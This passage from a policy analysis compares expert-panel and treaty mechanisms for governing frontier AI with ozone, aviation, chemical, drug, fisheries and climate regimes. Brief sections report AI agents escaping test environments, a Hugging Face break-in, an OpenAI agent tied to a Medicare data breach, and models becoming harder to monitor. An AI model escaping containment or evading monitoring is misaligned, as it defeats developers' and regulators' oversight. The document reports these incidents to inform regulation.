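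The experts in this system cannot change rules or propose changes. They have influence because governments must, on a set schedule, ask for their findings and then meet to review the controls. The technology panel also helped governments by showing which uses of CFCs had workable replacements. An AI panel would find it harder to show that developers could afford a tighter rule, because a developer that cannot release its most capable model has no equivalent product to sell instead.

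A frontier AI treaty could still copy the division between adjustments and amendments. For example, if it required independent tests for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the parties could lower that threshold by a two-thirds vote after an expert review. Adding a new kind of duty, such as a limit on how companies use unreleased models internally, would need ratification. A government that joined would know which obligations the other parties could change without its consent.

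### Aviation standards, which bind unless a country objects

ICAO's rules for changing standards give each country more discretion. Under the Chicago Convention, a commission of aviation specialists reviews proposals for new standards. Countries nominate its members, who sit as experts rather than as national delegates. The commission sends its recommendation to the ICAO Council, a group of member states elected by the full membership. The Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. The standard takes effect after about three months unless a majority of all member states register disapproval, so a government that does nothing is treated as accepting it.

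A country that departs from an ICAO standard must file a notice with ICAO, called a "difference", and has 60 days to do so after ICAO amends a standard. ICAO passes the notices on so that airlines and foreign regulators can learn where local rules diverge. Many governments file late or not at all, so the published differences are an unreliable guide to what countries do.

A country that files a difference from an ICAO standard may lose some benefits. Other countries must recognise its certificates of airworthiness only if its requirements at least equal ICAO's minimum standards, and they may refuse entry to an aircraft that falls short. The Chicago Convention also allows no differences over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone. No single government controls that airspace, and two aircraft following different rules could collide.

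For AI, a country could give formal notice that its rules differ from a common testing standard, and others could then refuse to accept its test results. That would matter to a developer that wanted to sell its model abroad, but it would do little about dangers that arise before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. For those dangers, a treaty might allow no differences in the rules on containing agents during training, as aviation rules do over the high seas.

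### How one objection stops a listing

The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 regulates international trade in hazardous chemicals. The parties list chemicals without banning them. Each country receives guidance on a listed chemical's risks and decides whether to allow imports. Exporting countries must make their companies respect that decision.

Listing usually begins when countries in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted a chemical and notified the secretariat. A committee of government-designated experts then checks the notifications against the convention's criteria and recommends whether to list the chemical. The conference of the parties decides by consensus, so a single objection can block the committee's recommendation.

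Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer, and the committee has recommended listing it. Governments failed to agree in 2006 and at every regular conference since, most recently in 2025. Canada, then an exporter, was an early opponent. It dropped its opposition in 2012, but a group that included Russia and Kazakhstan, both large producers, blocked the listing at the next conference. For about twenty years, a few governments have stopped others from gaining a right to be warned and to refuse.

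A calculation shows why persuading one opponent made so little difference. If each of *n* governments independently has a probability *q* of objecting, the chance that none objects is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 165 governments, roughly the number in the Rotterdam Convention, and a 1% chance of objection from each, that is 0.99<sup>165</sup>, or about 19%. With ten governments it would be about 90%. Real governments don't decide independently, and producers are much more likely than others to object, but the calculation shows how a large membership can lead to deadlock even when each government rarely objects. Under a two-thirds rule, if all 165 governments voted, it would take at least 56 opponents to block a listing.

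Some parties have proposed letting a three-quarters majority decide when consensus fails. This would require amending the convention, and the amendment would bind only governments that accepted it. Negotiators of an AI treaty would therefore do well to settle the voting rule for future changes at the beginning, before anyone knows whose model the first change will affect.

### What the EU's scientific panel can set off

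The EU's AI Act is the clearest working example of an expert panel tied to binding rules for frontier AI. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can formally warn it about a model.

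According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the EU AI Act's scientific panel can adopt a warning, called a qualified alert, by simple majority. It can do so if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk and should carry the extra duties. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

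An alert does not oblige the Commission to act against anyone. Under Article 90 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "may exercise" its powers to assess the matter after informing the AI Board, where the member states sit. The Commission must decide how to respond to a reasoned warning, but the article does not require it to investigate, or to explain publicly why it has not. In this respect, an alert constrains the Commission less than "comply or explain" would.

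The Commission can demand documents and information, and can evaluate the model or appoint experts, including panel members, to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk after an alert, which makes the developer subject to the extra duties.

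The Commission can use most of these powers without an alert, and has already done so. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, mentions no alert but does not rule one out.

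The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on its expert panel to keep watch in the meantime. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so for ten of those twelve months nobody could issue an alert. Giving experts the power to trigger action is of no use if the body they are supposed to alert can delay appointing them.

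So far the panel has had more effect informally. After a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, its members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, including whether the EU had been affected and what they had since changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

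The UN Scientific Panel studied one of the same incidents but could not compel either company to provide information. The EU's experts cannot do so themselves either, but a third of them can propose a request for information, which has legal force if the Commission agrees to send it. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic first supplied documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office judged them insufficient before sending its formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

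The Commission still depends heavily on what companies know and disclose. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

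The law may also not cover the incidents that worry people most. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* offers a possible counterargument from people familiar with the case, who say the companies may have failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. The same people expected formal proceedings by about January 2027, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. If the exemption applies, the panel could issue a well-founded alert about how a company trains its agents, but the company might have no duty that the Commission could enforce.

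### A code written by experts

The EU AI Act sets short, general duties for frontier developers. For instance, it requires them to evaluate a model with systemic risk but does not specify which tests to run. Lawmakers left that to a Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025 as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. More than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, commented on successive drafts.

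The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary and does not replace the law, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. A developer that signs may use the Code to show that it meets its legal duties. The Code is still more than a voluntary pledge, because a developer that refuses to sign has the same duties and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets them. The Commission has also warned that developers that refuse may receive more requests for information.

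The difference is clearest on independent testing. Virkkunen told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, but the Act's article on evaluation does not specify who must carry it out. Under the Code, signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that its own tests are adequate, and the Commission would have to judge whether they are.

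OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the AI Act.

Member states have much less choice than developers, because the Act largely prevents them from setting stricter rules of their own. Its exceptions let them, for example, give workers more protection or limit police use of facial recognition. The Act does not cover national security. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. France, for instance, could not simply pass a law requiring a public institute to approve every frontier model before its release on the EU market. It could ask the Commission to use its powers, or try to persuade the other member states to change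 the Act.

France would be in this position even if it had voted against the Act, because EU members agreed decades ago that a qualified majority can pass such laws. Governments outside the EU have made no comparable agreement, so they could copy the panel and the Code much more easily than the authority behind them.

### Who may trigger a rule, and who may stop it

These cases differ mainly in who can start a change, how many governments can stop it, what happens if nobody responds, and whether one government can stay out.

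| | Ozone adjustment | Aviation standard | Chemical listing | EU alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts it** | Any party, after expert reviews | ICAO, with advice from a specialist commission | Countries that have already restricted the chemical | A majority of the panel |
| **Who can stop it** | More than a third of those voting, or half of either group of countries | More than a third of the Council, or a majority of all members | Any one party | The Commission |
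| **If a government or the Commission stays silent** | The adjustment binds it | The standard applies to it | Its silence counts as consent to the listing | Nothing further happens |
| **Whether one government can opt out** | Only by leaving the protocol | Yes, by filing a difference | No, but it may still allow imports | No member state can |

Experts' power to start the process matters most when the people in charge are reluctant to investigate. Under the Rotterdam Convention, experts begin work only after countries have acted, which would be late for a model already in use. The EU's panel can issue an alert about a new danger on its own initiative. To guard against frivolous alerts, the AI Act requires a majority and a statement of reasons. A government worried about overreach could ask for a larger majority, but raising the requirement much further would let a small group of cautious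 or well-connected members block a warning.

Governments that host frontier developers will care most about being able to block decisions. Under a plain two-thirds majority, countries with no such companies could impose requirements on those that have them, and the United States would be very unlikely to join on those terms. The Montreal Protocol addresses this problem by requiring a majority in each of two groups. An AI treaty could likewise require a majority of the countries that host frontier developers and a majority of those that don't. But if only the United States and China counted as hosts, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. The rule would work better with five or six hosts, which gives negotiators a reason to define the group broadly.

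ICAO's standards take effect if governments do nothing, whereas an alert from the EU's scientific panel has no effect if the Commission ignores it. The AI Act does, however, use the aviation approach for its compute threshold. The Commission can propose to change the 10<sup>25</sup> figure, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. A treaty could treat expert findings the same way. If the panel judged that a model had crossed a capability threshold, the model would need outside testing unless governments voted otherwise.

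An opt-out makes joining less risky for a government, and filing it publicly produces useful information. But if opting out has no consequences, governments are again tempted to be lax while others are strict, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Aviation rules limit this temptation by letting countries turn away substandard aircraft from other countries. An AI treaty would need something similar, such as a right to exclude untested models.

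Safety institutes offer a slower way to connect experts with binding rules. In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) proposes that they help write technical standards, which are voluntary until a law refers to them. Governments can do this without negotiating a new treaty. Fort expects a small group of like-minded countries to be quick and expert but lack legitimacy, and a global body to be more legitimate but slower and less expert. The main international standards organisations typically revise their standards every five years, which is a poor fit for frontier AI unless their committees choose to move faster.

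### Whether consequences politicise the experts

The main objection to tying expert panels to binding rules is that attaching consequences to a panel's findings politicises the evidence. Governments and companies may appoint friendly experts, pressure the others, or dispute every sentence of a report. Bengio raised the same objection to letting the UN panel recommend policies.

The Montreal Protocol offers some support for this. Its scientific assessments kept their authority through decades of binding decisions, even though its technology panel relied heavily on experts from industry. Expert advice on exemptions was more exposed to politics. Developed countries were due to stop most uses of methyl bromide, a fumigant, in 2005, but farmers with no practical alternative could get exemptions, and a committee of experts assessed each request. The United States asked for exemptions covering more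 than a third of its former use, other governments objected, and the parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting in 2004 to settle the matter. Governments also negotiated over the committee's working methods. The committee's judgments about particular crops came close to deciding who could keep using the chemical, whereas a finding about the upper atmosphere left many decisions to governments.

Opponents of a rule do not always need to corrupt the science behind it. The countries that produce chrysotile could let the committee's recommendation stand and object at the conference. Giving governments a veto may therefore protect the experts from interference, but in this case it did so by letting governments stop the experts' advice from taking effect.

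Expert bodies can be politicised even when they have no legal force. Ho and colleagues name politicisation as a key challenge for their proposed expert commission, which would have no power to set rules. Fort reports that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards are generally voluntary, has attracted criticism for politically motivated proposals, and that some large American companies have stopped taking part.

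The EU's panel is better protected against company influence than the UN's. Its members must have no conflicts of interest with AI providers and must publish declarations of their interests, while the UN panel includes employees of large technology companies. However, at least 80% of the EU panel's members come from the EU and its close European partners, and the companies now under scrutiny are American. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. If the panel issued an alert about an American model, critics could accuse it of serving European industry, however good its evidence was.

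The people who write the rules also overlap considerably with those who advise on enforcing them. Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung all helped lead the drafting of the Code, and the European Commission lists them as panel members. They know the Code's purpose better than almost anyone, but they may be slow to conclude that it is inadequate. During the drafting, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about pressure from developers, who had separate workshops with the drafters that most participants could not attend.

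On this evidence, legal consequences increase the pressure on experts, especially when their finding nearly decides a valuable case. A treaty can reduce that pressure by asking experts narrow factual questions and attaching modest consequences to their answers. For example, a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold could require an outside test and a public decision by the government within a fixed time, without itself blocking release. The developer would still have a reason to contest the finding, but a much weaker one than if the experts' approval were the final requirement for release.

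## Do governments follow advice they may reject?

Advice with no legal effect may still constrain a government if ignoring it would lose votes or damage the government's reputation. One way to test this is to compare what experts recommended with what governments then did. There are only a few such cases in frontier AI, and the best documented is in California. Drug approval, fishing limits and climate targets have much longer records.

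### California's expert report and SB 53

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the developers of the most expensive AI models. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards. Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but said any state law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

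He asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025. It said it was not arguing for or against any particular bill, and it offered principles that officials "could consider". Some of the principles were still fairly definite. For example, the report called third-party risk assessment "essential" because developers alone cannot fully understand their models' risks.

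Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced that the bill "builds on recommendations" from the report. It follows some of those recommendations more closely than others.

| What the report favoured | What SB 53 does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish how they assess and reduce risks, to clear standards | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, but the law sets no standards for them | Mostly adopted |
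| Developers or distributors publish more about training data and how people use the models | Adds no such duty | Dropped |
| Outsiders assess the risks | Developers must describe how they use outside assessors and how far they involved them | Weakened |
| Outside researchers get legal protection when they test models | Adds no such protection | Dropped |
| Whistleblowers get protection, possibly even when nobody has broken a law | Protects employees who work on safety and report a serious danger, but not contractors | Partly adopted |
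| Developers must report incidents and users may | Developers have 15 days to report, and the public may report too | Adopted |
| Thresholds don't rest on compute alone or on generic measures of company size, and are easy to update | Covers models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with the heaviest duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Weakened |

The third row matters most for independent testing. A developer can comply with SB 53 by testing its own model and reporting that no outsider was involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (September 2025), lists the audits among the provisions removed "to address opposition concerns". The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and took developers' assessments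 of the risks from internal use out of public view. Developers now send summaries of those assessments to the state's emergency office in confidence.

SB 53's thresholds are almost the reverse of what the experts wanted. Bommasani and colleagues warned against relying on compute alone and against using generic measures of company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models. SB 53 combines compute with revenue. Legislators also removed the state attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The experts had advised making thresholds adaptable, and the law responds by having the state's technology department recommend changes each year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can adopt these changes, so it may ignore the department's advice too.

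It is hard to tell how much the report changed. SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protection, outside audits and public safety documents, so Wiener had little need for experts to suggest them. The report's case for incident reporting built on a recommendation by the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal panel that had included some of the same experts. The report's main effect was probably on Newsom. He had asked for a law grounded in evidence, and experts he had chosen had now supplied it, which made a second veto harder to defend.

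The report may also have limited what legislators attempted. Its principles did not include a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and legislators did not revive the one in SB 1047. A governor who wants less regulation can therefore gain from commissioning a cautious report, even if he then follows most of it.

### Australia shelves its guardrails

Australia's government drafted more demanding rules than California's but adopted none of them. In February 2024 it appointed a temporary group of 12 experts to advise on guardrails for high-risk AI. That September the industry minister, Ed Husic, published ten proposed guardrails for public comment. The guardrails would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to test their systems, monitor them after release, let people intervene, and show through an assessment that they had complied. The proposal also covered the most capable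 general-purpose models.

The government decided not to impose the guardrails in its National AI Plan, issued in December 2025 under a new industry minister, Tim Ayres. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this a "major reversal". According to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, the plan promised instead to build on "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", and gave a new AI Safety Institute the job of monitoring and testing AI. The law firm MinterEllison, in *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, adds that there will be no standalone AI Act. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, judged that the government had given business what it wanted.

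But ministers could point to other advisers. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which independently advises the Australian government on economic policy, had recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews established where existing law fell short. When its advisers disagree, a government can reject the advice of some and still claim to be following expert advice. The UN Scientific Panel could face the same problem in any country whose own economists or security officials are less worried about AI than the panel's members.

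The breach of the Medicare statistics portal came to light nine months after the plan. It gave supporters of mandatory rules a vivid example, but it was a weak test of the ten guardrails. OpenAI's agent was still in testing and the company is American, so rules written mainly for AI that Australians buy and use might not have applied to the agent.

### Advisers who can be dismissed

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the acting US secretary of homeland security, Benjamine Huffman, ended every membership on the department's advisory committees. Reuters reported that his letter cited "eliminating the misuse of resources" as the reason. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* quoted a spokesperson as saying that the department would "no longer tolerate" committees whose agendas undermined its national security mission.

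In March, the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which had advised on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The notice was issued under an executive order to shrink the federal bureaucracy. The board's members had included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and Fei-Fei Li, who was then leading the California report.

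The department dismissed all its advisers at once, so this does not show that anyone objected to the board's views on AI, but it does show how little protection a panel has if no statute requires it to exist. In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), the writer accepted that every president may choose his own advisers but called the sudden dismissals "brash and shortsighted" and warned that they would delay work required by law. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), someone who had served on or worked with two of the department's committees was more worried about the replacements, and predicted that they would tell the department what it wanted to hear.

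### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may ask a committee of outside experts to vote on whether to approve a drug, but can disregard the vote. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed the minutes of 409 committee meetings from 2010 to 2021 and checked what the agency did next. The FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88%.

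That figure combines votes for and against approval. When a committee votes for a new drug, the manufacturer also wants the FDA to approve it, so following the advice upsets few people. How often the FDA follows negative votes is a better test of whether advice constrains the agency.

| | One year after the vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive vote: FDA approved the drug** | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
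| **Negative vote: FDA had not approved it** | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

(The totals fall in the second column because it leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

After one year, the FDA had followed negative votes about as often as positive ones. Over the longer period, it approved a third of the drugs its advisers had voted against. Some of those approvals came after new evidence had arrived, so they did not really go against the advice. Among the drugs the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, which is long enough for a company to run another trial. But the FDA usually did not ask the committee to review the new evidence. It also approved two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, before getting the trial results its advisers had wanted it to wait for.

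So a negative vote more often delayed approval considerably than prevented it. For a frontier model, a delay that long could have almost the same effect as a refusal, since several newer models would probably have overtaken it by the time it was approved.

The FDA has since disagreed with its advisers more often. *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026) cites analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, who found that the agency went against three of its seven committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to prove much, since at the old rate the FDA would still go against three or more of them about 9% of the time by chance. In one of the three cases, the FDA was more cautious than its advisers and rejected a drug they had supported.

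The fall in the number of meetings is clearer evidence of change. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs* reported seven meetings in 2025, down from 22 in the same period of 2024. KFF Health News's *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* quoted George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, as saying that committees would do better to study general questions, such as which outcomes a trial for a muscle disease should measure. He later denied saying that the agency would abandon its panels, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*. Meetings on drugs resumed in spring 2026 after a nine-month gap.

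Tidmarsh's suggestion has some merit, because advice on methods can improve many decisions at once. But it would also make the agency's refusals to follow advice much harder to see. The public can tell when the FDA approves a drug after its advisers vote ten to one against it, but not whether the agency has seriously considered a general report on trial design. The UN Scientific Panel's reports on AI are general reports of this kind.

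### EU ministers and fishing limits

Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises how much of each fish stock Europe's fleets can sustainably catch. Ministers from EU countries then negotiate the legal limits in private. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared the limits with the advice for 2001 to 2015. Ministers exceeded the advice in roughly seven out of ten of the about 1,500 decisions that had advice to compare, and the total catch they allowed was on average 20% above the recommended amount.

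An earlier study, *Fisheries mismanagement*, found much the same for 11 stocks from 1987 to 2011. Ministers exceeded the advice in 68% of decisions, and their limits averaged 33% above it. The EU's 2002 fisheries policy reform seems to have made no difference.

The advice did have some influence, as ministers moved towards the scientists' numbers even though they did not often accept them. The excess that Carpenter and colleagues measured fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, while ministers went on exceeding the advice about as often as before. Counting decisions only as "followed" or "not followed" would have missed this improvement.

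Ministers exceeded the advice most where it called for the largest cuts. Spain and Portugal faced the largest recommended cuts and got limits 37% above the advice, while countries around the Baltic faced smaller cuts and generally got smaller excesses. Across countries, the size of the recommended change accounted for a little over half of the variation in the excess. Inertia alone would produce this pattern, even if Spanish ministers were no better at negotiating than others. If ministers keep last year's limit of 100 tonnes, it is 43% above the advice when scientists recommend 70 tonnes, but counts as following the advice when they recommend 110. A government that leaves frontier AI unregulated is also keeping existing policy in place.

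Many EU catch limits still exceeded scientific advice after a 2013 law required sustainable fishing by 2020. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *EU Fisheries Management Still Not in Line With Scientific Advice* (2020) found that 48% of the limits for 2020 exceeded the advice, up from 42% the year before. Britain has made slow progress since it left the EU. The share of its limits in line with the advice rose from 34% in 2020 to 46% in 2025, then fell to 42% in 2026, according to the Blue Marine Foundation, a conservation charity.

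These percentages depend on judgement, because the areas that catch limits cover often don't match the areas that scientists assess. The UK government's *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* calls the comparison highly complex for that reason. Carpenter and colleagues asked the European Commission how it matched the areas but got no answer.

Even following the advice might not have been enough. *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), from the GEOMAR ocean research centre in Kiel, argues that scientists have systematically overestimated the size of the stocks. Acceptance rates measure how often governments follow expert advice, even when that advice is wrong.

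### Climate targets and the duty to explain

Britain's Climate Change Committee has more legal support than the FDA's committees or ICES, since ministers must give reasons for departing from the carbon budgets it recommends. Ministers set all of the first six budgets, which run from 2008 to 2037, at essentially the recommended levels. In 2019 they also adopted the committee's recommended target of net zero emissions by 2050, within about two months of receiving the advice.

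The government came closest to rejecting the advice on the fourth budget. In 2011 the Treasury and the business department resisted the recommended level, and the cabinet accepted it only with a promise to review it in 2014. The review left the budget unchanged. To loosen it, the government would have had to publish its reasons, and the evidence had not shifted to support a looser budget.

Governments have followed the Committee's advice on policies, such as how fast to insulate homes or install heat pumps, much less closely. Ministers need only respond to its progress reports on these policies. In 2024 the Committee judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the emission cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's climate plans did not satisfy the Act.

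This fits the idea that a duty to explain constrains a government more than a duty to reply, but the timing of the budgets explains it equally well. Ministers set the first three budgets together in 2009, but they have set each later one about 12 years before it begins, so most of its cost falls on their successors, whereas policies cost money and lose votes immediately. Six budgets under one law are not enough evidence to separate the effect of the duty from the appeal of a distant deadline.

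### Why a high acceptance rate can mislead

An advisory panel that wants influence may learn to recommend only what its government will accept. A government can also ask only questions whose likely answers it favors. Either way, the acceptance rate rises while the advice has less effect on what the government does.

Suppose experts consider 20 safety requirements for frontier AI worthwhile. Ten are cheap for developers to meet, such as publishing a safety policy, and the government accepts 90% of recommendations to adopt these. The other ten are costly, such as an outside test that can block a release, and it accepts 20% of those recommendations. Without advice, it would have adopted eight of the cheap requirements and none of the costly ones. The table shows the average outcome under three kinds of advice.

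| What the panel recommends | Recommendations | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Requirements added by the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 requirements | 20 | 11 | 55% | 3 |
| The cheap ones and two costly ones | 12 | 9.4 | 78% | 1.4 |
| Only the cheap ones | 10 | 9 | 90% | 1 |

The panel with the best record achieves the least and adds none of the costly requirements, while the panel that recommends everything adds two of them. The example assumes that asking for more doesn't make the government less willing to listen. If an ambitious list led ministers to dismiss the whole report, the modest panel could achieve more, and experts who hold back may expect ministers to react this way.

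The FDA's 88% agreement rate may partly reflect its choice of when to consult its committees. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the figure: the advisers persuade the agency, they predict what it was going to do anyway, or it arranges the meetings to favour the decision it wants. They also cite an earlier finding that committees reviewed over half of new drugs before approval in 2010 and only 6% in 2021. The agency could have maintained a high agreement rate while rarely consulting experts. Selection can also lower the rate, because the FDA will disagree with its committees more often if it mostly sends them difficult drugs rather than routine ones.

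ICES has less room to be strategic because it advises on the main commercial fish stocks every year, based on a stated aim, whether or not ministers will like the catch it recommends. Its low acceptance rate is therefore probably a better guide to how governments treat unwelcome advice than the FDA's high rate.

California's report is near the other end. The governor who commissioned it had just vetoed a strict bill, and the report mostly describes what policymakers could consider. The UN Scientific Panel has no acceptance rate because it makes no recommendations.

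### What goes with acceptance, and what carries over to AI

Cost to industry best fits the pattern of which advice governments followed. California dropped the audits but kept the duty to publish safety information, which Bommasani and colleagues say is fairly cheap because companies already produce much of it. EU ministers departed furthest from the advice where it required the deepest cuts, and British ministers accepted distant targets more readily than immediate policies. An outside test that could delay the release of a frontier model would be one of the costly recommendations.

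Existing legal powers do most to get advice followed when a government can follow it by doing nothing. A new drug stays off the American market until the FDA approves it, so a cautious committee need only persuade the agency to wait. In most countries, a cautious AI panel would have to persuade a legislature to act. EU fisheries ministers had the power to follow scientific advice on catch limits, but they could please their fleets by keeping last year's limits.

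Requiring governments to explain why they reject advice probably helps too, though the evidence comes largely from one British law. The requirement works best when the advice contains a number, because anyone can see whether ministers have departed from it. A panel on frontier AI could recommend a compute threshold, for example. It would be much harder to tell whether a government had followed advice to test models "adequately".

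Public attention raises the price of refusing, but not reliably. FDA committees must normally meet in public, and the agency's reputation suffered after it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, against a nearly unanimous vote. It still went on overruling its advisers in later years. In Australia a public consultation on the guardrails did not save them. (Asbestos exporters have likewise blocked expert advice under the Rotterdam Convention for years, in full view of other governments.)

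The drug comparison would apply best to a country that licensed each frontier model and asked a panel to vote on it. Even then, the panel would lack evidence as dependable as a large clinical trial. Carbon budgets show how a duty to explain might work, but AI has no agreed measure of danger comparable to tonnes of carbon dioxide in climate policy. California is the closest example in subject, but it is a single case, and the same governor blocked the first bill, commissioned the advice and signed the second bill.

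Fishing looks like the best guide to the politics of AI safety advice. A minister who allows too much fishing pleases voters at home this year, while other countries share the damage later. A government that goes easy on its AI developers is in much the same position. The comparison may understate the problem for AI. EU ministers could bind one another to a common limit every year, so each could cut its own fleet's catch knowing that the others had to do the same, yet they still ignored much of the scientific advice. Governments that regulate frontier AI separately don't have that assurance, so they have more reason to reject advice that would burden their developers.

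## Do binding agreements change what governments do?

Supporters of a frontier AI treaty expect it to provide the assurance that separate national rules lack, because it would require every member to regulate its developers. This works only if legal obligations change how governments behave, and there is little evidence that they usually do.

### The largest review of treaty effects

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to collect every study that had measured what a treaty among three or more countries achieved. They went through 24,096 records and kept 224 studies. Only 82 of these reported their results fully enough to be combined, which gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

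The studies measured very different outcomes, from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the researchers converted the results into z-statistics, each of which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). They counted a field of treaties as showing an effect if its combined result was clearly different from zero.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Poirier and Hoffman's policy brief *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* adds that some treaties may have done harm. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments join human-rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking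 them.

The researchers compared four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with larger effects. This is a reason to doubt that an AI treaty would work well if it relied on governments reporting on themselves.

The timing of treaties' effects also casts some doubt on whether legal obligation causes them. Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies found much smaller effects from ratification than from signing, and none from entry into force. Yet signing commits a state to very little. Hoffman infers that treaties work mainly by changing what governments consider normal. But governments often change their laws before they ratify, so that they comply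 from the first day. A study that measured change from ratification onwards would miss this, even if the coming obligation had caused it.

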